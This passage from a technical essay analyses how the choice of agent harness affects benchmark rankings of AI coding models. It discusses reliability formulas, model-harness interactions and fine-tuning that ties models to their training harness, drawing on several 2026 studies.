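$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_Tn_H}}.$$

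The variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures differences between models that hold across tasks and harnesses. The next two terms measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything else, including chance. There are $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses. The formula has no term for the harness's main effect because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

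More tasks shrink only the terms divided by $n_T$. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H},$$

which stays below 1 as long as the models' advantages depend on the harness. Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 3.3.

| Invented design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in 2 harnesses | 100 | 0.71 |
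| Unlimited tasks in 2 harnesses | Unlimited | 0.75 |
| 25 tasks in 4 harnesses | 100 | 0.78 |

With the same 100 attempts per model, spreading them over four harnesses is more useful here than any number of extra tasks in two.

Hardy and colleagues found that reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking systems, meaning fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. The lowest value, for the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.38. With unlimited tasks, that benchmark's reliability for ranking models would rise only to 0.153, and reliability would rise by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine.

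The two ranges are compatible. If a model does well only in one harness, that advantage counts as a real difference when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. A company deploying a particular model and harness together can therefore rely on the system ranking, but crediting the model requires results from several harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses agree on how the models rank. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, but the 95% interval for the lower figure is 0.004 to 0.577. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks should raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another.

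These estimates apply only to the models and harnesses on the leaderboard. A group of nearly tied models would lower the reliability of any benchmark, even one with good tasks. Most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with specialized ones, and the models' relative scores may differ more between those harnesses than between two mature coding harnesses.

### Missing combinations

If the company in the first example had never run the new model in the new harness, it could estimate that result only by adding the two separate gains. It would predict 55%, but the true figure is 70%. A statistical model that leaves out the interaction estimates every untested combination this way.

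Real leaderboards leave many pairs of model and harness untested. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark each. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models but only 14 pairs of model and harness, so just one model ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues' method still estimates the interaction for USACO, but the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few pairs. Combining the benchmarks helps, though the connection between them depends largely on one harness that appears on eight of the nine.

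On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. The model-harness pairs missing from that leaderboard aren't a random sample, because a team that expects a poor result may not submit it.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran a much larger planned experiment, with eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

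The models ran from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide range was almost certain. There were also twice as many models as harnesses, and a range tends to grow with the number of options.

Each model ran in only two harnesses, a shared one called Terminus-2 and its own developer's, so Claude never ran in Codex and GPT never ran in Claude Code. The estimate for Codex therefore comes only from GPT models, and applying it to other models assumes that they would gain as much from Codex. Shi and colleagues could test that assumption by running one Claude model in Codex and one GPT model in Claude Code on a sample of the same tasks.

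## Judging a model that was trained inside its harness

Swapping the harness keeps the model's weights fixed but can put the model in conditions it was never trained in. Developers often train a model on trajectories from one harness, and the model comes to rely on that harness's tools and routines. If it then does badly in another harness, the new harness may be worse or just unfamiliar to the model.

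### How a harness gets into the weights

Open coding models usually learn agent work through supervised fine-tuning. Developers record a stronger model solving tasks in some harness, keep mostly the successful trajectories, and train the smaller model to reproduce the stronger model's output at each step. That output includes the exact name of each tool, the order of its fields and the markers around each call. It also reflects habits, such as how many files the agent reads before its first edit. A model that learned to fix the date parser with an edit tool has learned the repair and the call format together. In a harness with only a command line, it has to make the same repair in a format it may never have used.

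In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by training two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 12,000 successful trajectories each. The same teacher model produced both sets from the same collection of tasks, but in different harnesses. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each copy solved.

| Training harness | Tested in mini-SWE-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
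|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model solved 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands, so training on thousands of successful examples from mini-SWE-agent did not improve its score there. Averaged over both harnesses, the two copies' scores are only about 2 points apart, and the interaction between copy and harness accounts for 95% of the variation among the four scores. Someone who tested both copies only in OpenHands would conclude that one was almost three times as good as the other.

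### Four open models in four harnesses

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four fine-tuned models and their two base models on the same benchmark.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
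| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model, which was trained in OpenHands, scores 49.7% in that harness but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The team took the OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models from published results, so differences in setup could explain part of each drop. But the team itself ran the Nebius model in Claude Code, where it still scored 25.6 points higher than in mini-SWE-agent.

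SWE-Lego's 8.4% has a simpler cause. OpenCode's parser could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most of its trajectories contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because their training context length conflicted with a fixed limit in the harness. The team fixed this by extending the models' context. Neither problem is evidence of how well these models plan.

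Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning caused the spread across harnesses, since the base models' scores vary less. In percentage points, Qwen3-32B's best and worst scores are 21 points apart, while those of the three models built on it are 28 to 44 points apart. But Qwen3-32B's best score is only 29%, so it can lose far fewer points. In its worst harness, it loses 72% of its best score, more than SERA (51%) or Nex-N1 (69%). Only SWE-Lego loses more, because of the parser.

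The gains from fine-tuning don't follow a single pattern either. Nebius gained 24.5 points over its base model in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, as one would expect if much of its training applied only to OpenHands. SWE-Lego also trained in OpenHands, yet gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). In 15 of the 16 combinations, the fine-tuned model beat its base model. The Orchard experiment is better evidence that training causes the dependence, because only the training harness differed.

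### Who writes the plan

Thangarajah and colleagues think much of the mismatch is in planning. They distinguish an explicit plan, which the model writes before it acts, from implicit planning, meaning habits such as when to stop reading and start editing. They argue partly by elimination. All four harnesses run the same basic loop, so they reason that the models can work in any of them and lack only the local planning conventions. But as they acknowledge, the harnesses also differ in tool formats, parsers and context handling. A more direct test would be to convert a model's familiar tool calls into the new harness's format and see whether its score recovers, which would mean the format was the problem.

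Their main experiment varied the author of the plan. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, carried out every plan in the same version of Claude Code.

| Who wrote the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2%, 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8%, 57.8% |

The Claude planners have two scores because the team tested them twice, once with the named model handling every planning call and once with Claude Code able to send some calls to lighter models.

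The team attributes the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans solely to their quality. But the planner could also explore the code for up to 500 turns before the usual 100 turns of execution, and the configuration without a plan had no such phase. It is fairer to compare the scores with Sonnet's plans and with the model's own plans, which differ by 9.6 points. That difference is real, since the standard error is about 2 points with one run of 500 tasks per setting.

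Even so, it may not all be planning. A planner that has read the code can name the faulty file or describe the fix, in which case the stronger model has done part of the debugging. To measure that part, testers could give the weaker model only Sonnet's list of relevant files.

Thangarajah and colleagues also point out that 15 points is more than the 8.4 points SWE-Lego lost between OpenHands and Claude Code. But a good plan could make up for that loss whatever its cause, so the comparison doesn't show that the loss came from planning.

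### Does learned planning carry over?

The team then tried to train planning into Qwen3-Coder-30B. Another model, GLM-4.7, planned and then executed tasks in Claude Code, and the team kept 576 of its successful trajectories. A copy of Qwen3-Coder trained on only the planning phase of these trajectories reached 53.8% without a plan, up from 42.8%. A copy trained on both phases reached 52.8%.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that both copies absorbed Claude Code's implicit planning, but the copies may equally have learned to use its tools. The planning data averaged about 25 turns per task, most of them presumably searches and file reads in Claude Code's format. The team did not train a copy on execution alone and acknowledges that the gains could partly reflect exposure to successful work of any kind.

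When the copies wrote a plan before acting, the one trained on both phases gained another 3.0 points and the one trained on planning alone lost 0.6. These changes differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so chance could explain the difference, though the team takes it as clean evidence that explicit and implicit planning are separate skills.

The copy trained on both phases then worked in two harnesses that were not in its training data.

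| Harness | No plan, before → after training | Own plan, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

Training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, where the gain could be chance. The paper reports larger gains in the last two, 7.0 and 3.4 points, because it compares the trained model using a plan with the untrained model using none. Some of the gain seems to carry over to other harnesses, but most of it stays in Claude Code. This fits the numbers better than the paper's conclusion that the model learned a transferable skill rather than memorizing one harness.

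The gain persisted in a newer release of Claude Code, where the trained model solved 54.6% of tasks without a plan and 57.2% with its own. There are no results for the untrained model in that release, so the size of the gain there is unknown.

### Returning a model to its own harness

*CoTrace* (2026) shows how misleading an unfamiliar harness can be. Its method alternates between improving a harness and training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for terminal tasks. In one version, the training data came only from the harness currently in use, and model updates increased the number of solved tasks by 6 out of 102. Another version added data from rival harnesses that the method later rejected. It had about five times as many trajectories, but none of its model updates passed the check for adoption. The two versions also differed in how fresh and varied their data were. The 6-task gain is probably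 somewhat inflated, because the method used the same 102 tasks to choose which updates to keep.

The resulting models then attempted 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, in mini-SWE-agent and in the harness that the process had adopted for each model. One model had been trained with reinforcement learning, which favors the actions that led to success in the model's own attempts at tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Its adopted harness |
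|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In mini-SWE-agent, fine-tuning seems to have lowered the model's score by 10 points. The fine-tuned model ended 155 of the 300 attempts without producing a patch, compared with only 64 in its own harness. Someone who saw only the mini-SWE-agent runs might well conclude that training had made the model give up early.

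A small change of harness may not have this effect. When the harness changed versions during training, the updated model solved 4 more tasks than the previous model under both versions, although 102 tasks are too few to rule out a modest interaction between model and harness.

Training in several harnesses may reduce a model's dependence on any one of them. Peng and colleagues trained their main model on 107,000 trajectories from mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. It solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands, and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which it had never used. Another model, with a published score of 62.4%, solved only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. Peng and colleagues' model also had more varied tasks and teachers, so the second harness may not be the only reason it did better in Kimi-CLI. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats, and its score still dropped to 15.6% in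 mini-SWE-agent.

### Strong models in a generic harness

These results come from small open models, and the strongest commercial models seem to depend less on a native harness. In Ramp's comparison, the strongest Claude models lost little or nothing in a generic harness, while some weaker models lost almost 10 points.

A model can score lower in its native harness than in another one. The investor Tunguz reports a test by Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor's harness, while Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor's. He concludes that harnesses affect performance more than models do, but this depends entirely on GPT-5.5's low score in Codex. Opus's two scores are 3.9 points apart, and so are the two models' scores in Cursor's harness. The gap between GPT-5.5's scores is probably not typical, since Arjmandi found no such gap for GPT-5.5 between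 Codex and a neutral harness.

Strong models may have practiced in many harnesses, or they may be good at working out an unfamiliar one from its instructions. Developers seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which. Ramp's generic harness is also an easy test of how a model handles unfamiliar tools, because it offers only a command line, which most coding models have probably used. A harder test would keep the native harness but rename its tools and reorder their fields. The tools would still do the same things, so any drop in performance would come from the unfamiliar format.

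### Which functions of a harness a model can learn

Training can also make a model less dependent on help from a harness. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning in an ordinary harness. Whenever all its attempts at a task failed, the model tried again in variants of the harness built to prevent particular failures, and it learned from those attempts. The researchers ran the final test in the ordinary harness.

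Before training, choosing a suitable harness variant for each task raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts by 14.2 percentage points. After training, it added only 0.8 points, because the model did almost as well in the ordinary harness. The model trained with the variants looked up how an interface worked before first using it in 67.6% of runs, compared with 38.2% after reinforcement learning without them. It repeated the same code in 9.8% of runs, compared with 30.1%. A language model labeled these behaviors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

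A model can't always learn to do what its harness does. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put a tiny model in a harness that checked each step and backtracked after mistakes. They then trained a second model of the same size, the student, on records of the harness at work. On puzzles and nested brackets, the student never matched the original model in its harness, however much data it had, although larger students did. A same-sized student could match the original model when the harness used a simpler backtracking rule, at least on problems like those in the student's training data. In a separate arithmetic test, a model that wrote out nearly every step did as well alone as in a harness.

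The same gap appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% in a harness that made 85 model calls per problem, while its student leveled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap, but a larger model would probably solve more problems even if it learned nothing from the harness.

Gai and colleagues also prove that a harness needs to ask the model at most *N*² questions to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of *N* points. The model only has to answer whether two given points have a direct link. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks about further links.

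A student without the harness must answer from the whole network, writing at most about $c\log_2 n$ symbols of reasoning for an input of length *n*, where *c* is a constant. If it can choose among *k* symbols at each position, the number of possible texts is

$$k^{c\log_2 n}=n^{c\log_2 k}.$$

This number grows slowly enough that a fixed-depth circuit can check every possible text at once. Reasoning this short therefore adds no fundamentally new power to a model with a fixed number of layers. If the student could still solve every network, NL would be contained in TC⁰, contrary to a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

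The theorem covers only very short reasoning, but real agents write thousands of tokens. Even in a plain harness, an agent can record finished steps in its session history, so a to-do list should be one of the easier functions for a model to take over. Functions that bring in outside information are different, because a model can learn to run tests but can't learn their results in advance.

### What "the model plans" can mean

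The claim that a model plans can be about how it behaves without a planning tool, how it behaves in an unfamiliar harness, or how retraining affects it. Each version of the claim needs its own comparison, and the test for planning is again whether the agent completes dependent steps in a workable order.

| Claim | Comparison | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans without the planning tool | The same harness with and without the tool and its instructions | Steps fall out of order without the tool |
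| The model plans in an unfamiliar harness | A harness absent from its training, once testers have checked that it can read the model's calls | Steps fall out of order although every call is readable |
| Retraining taught the model to plan | The model before and after retraining, and a copy retrained on equally many examples without plans | The copy plans just as well |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the planning-tool ablation, the largest Nemotron model solved about as many tasks without the tool as with it, but it still had the same harness and file tools. That result supports a claim about planning without the tool in that harness. Someone who wants to move the model to another harness needs another test.

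Suppose a model keeps its steps in order in 80 of 100 runs with the planning tool, in 76 without it and in 45 in a new harness. The model seems to plan well without the tool, but its lower score in the new harness may come partly from the call format. If the new harness could not read the model's calls in 30 of its runs, the model had no chance to carry out a plan in them. Testers should then fix the call format and repeat all 100 runs. Dropping those 30 runs would leave 45 successes in 70, but the remaining tasks might be easier.

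Retraining also makes it harder to tell which component deserves credit for a behavior. A planning tool may have shaped the trajectories from which a model learned to plan. Once the model has the habit, removing the tool changes nothing, so an ablation makes the tool look useless. The ablation measures only whether the model still needs the tool. To find out whether the habit came from the tool, developers would have to train another copy on trajectories from a harness without it. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, but Thangarajah and colleagues have released their trajectories, so another team could at least train the missing copy on execution alone.
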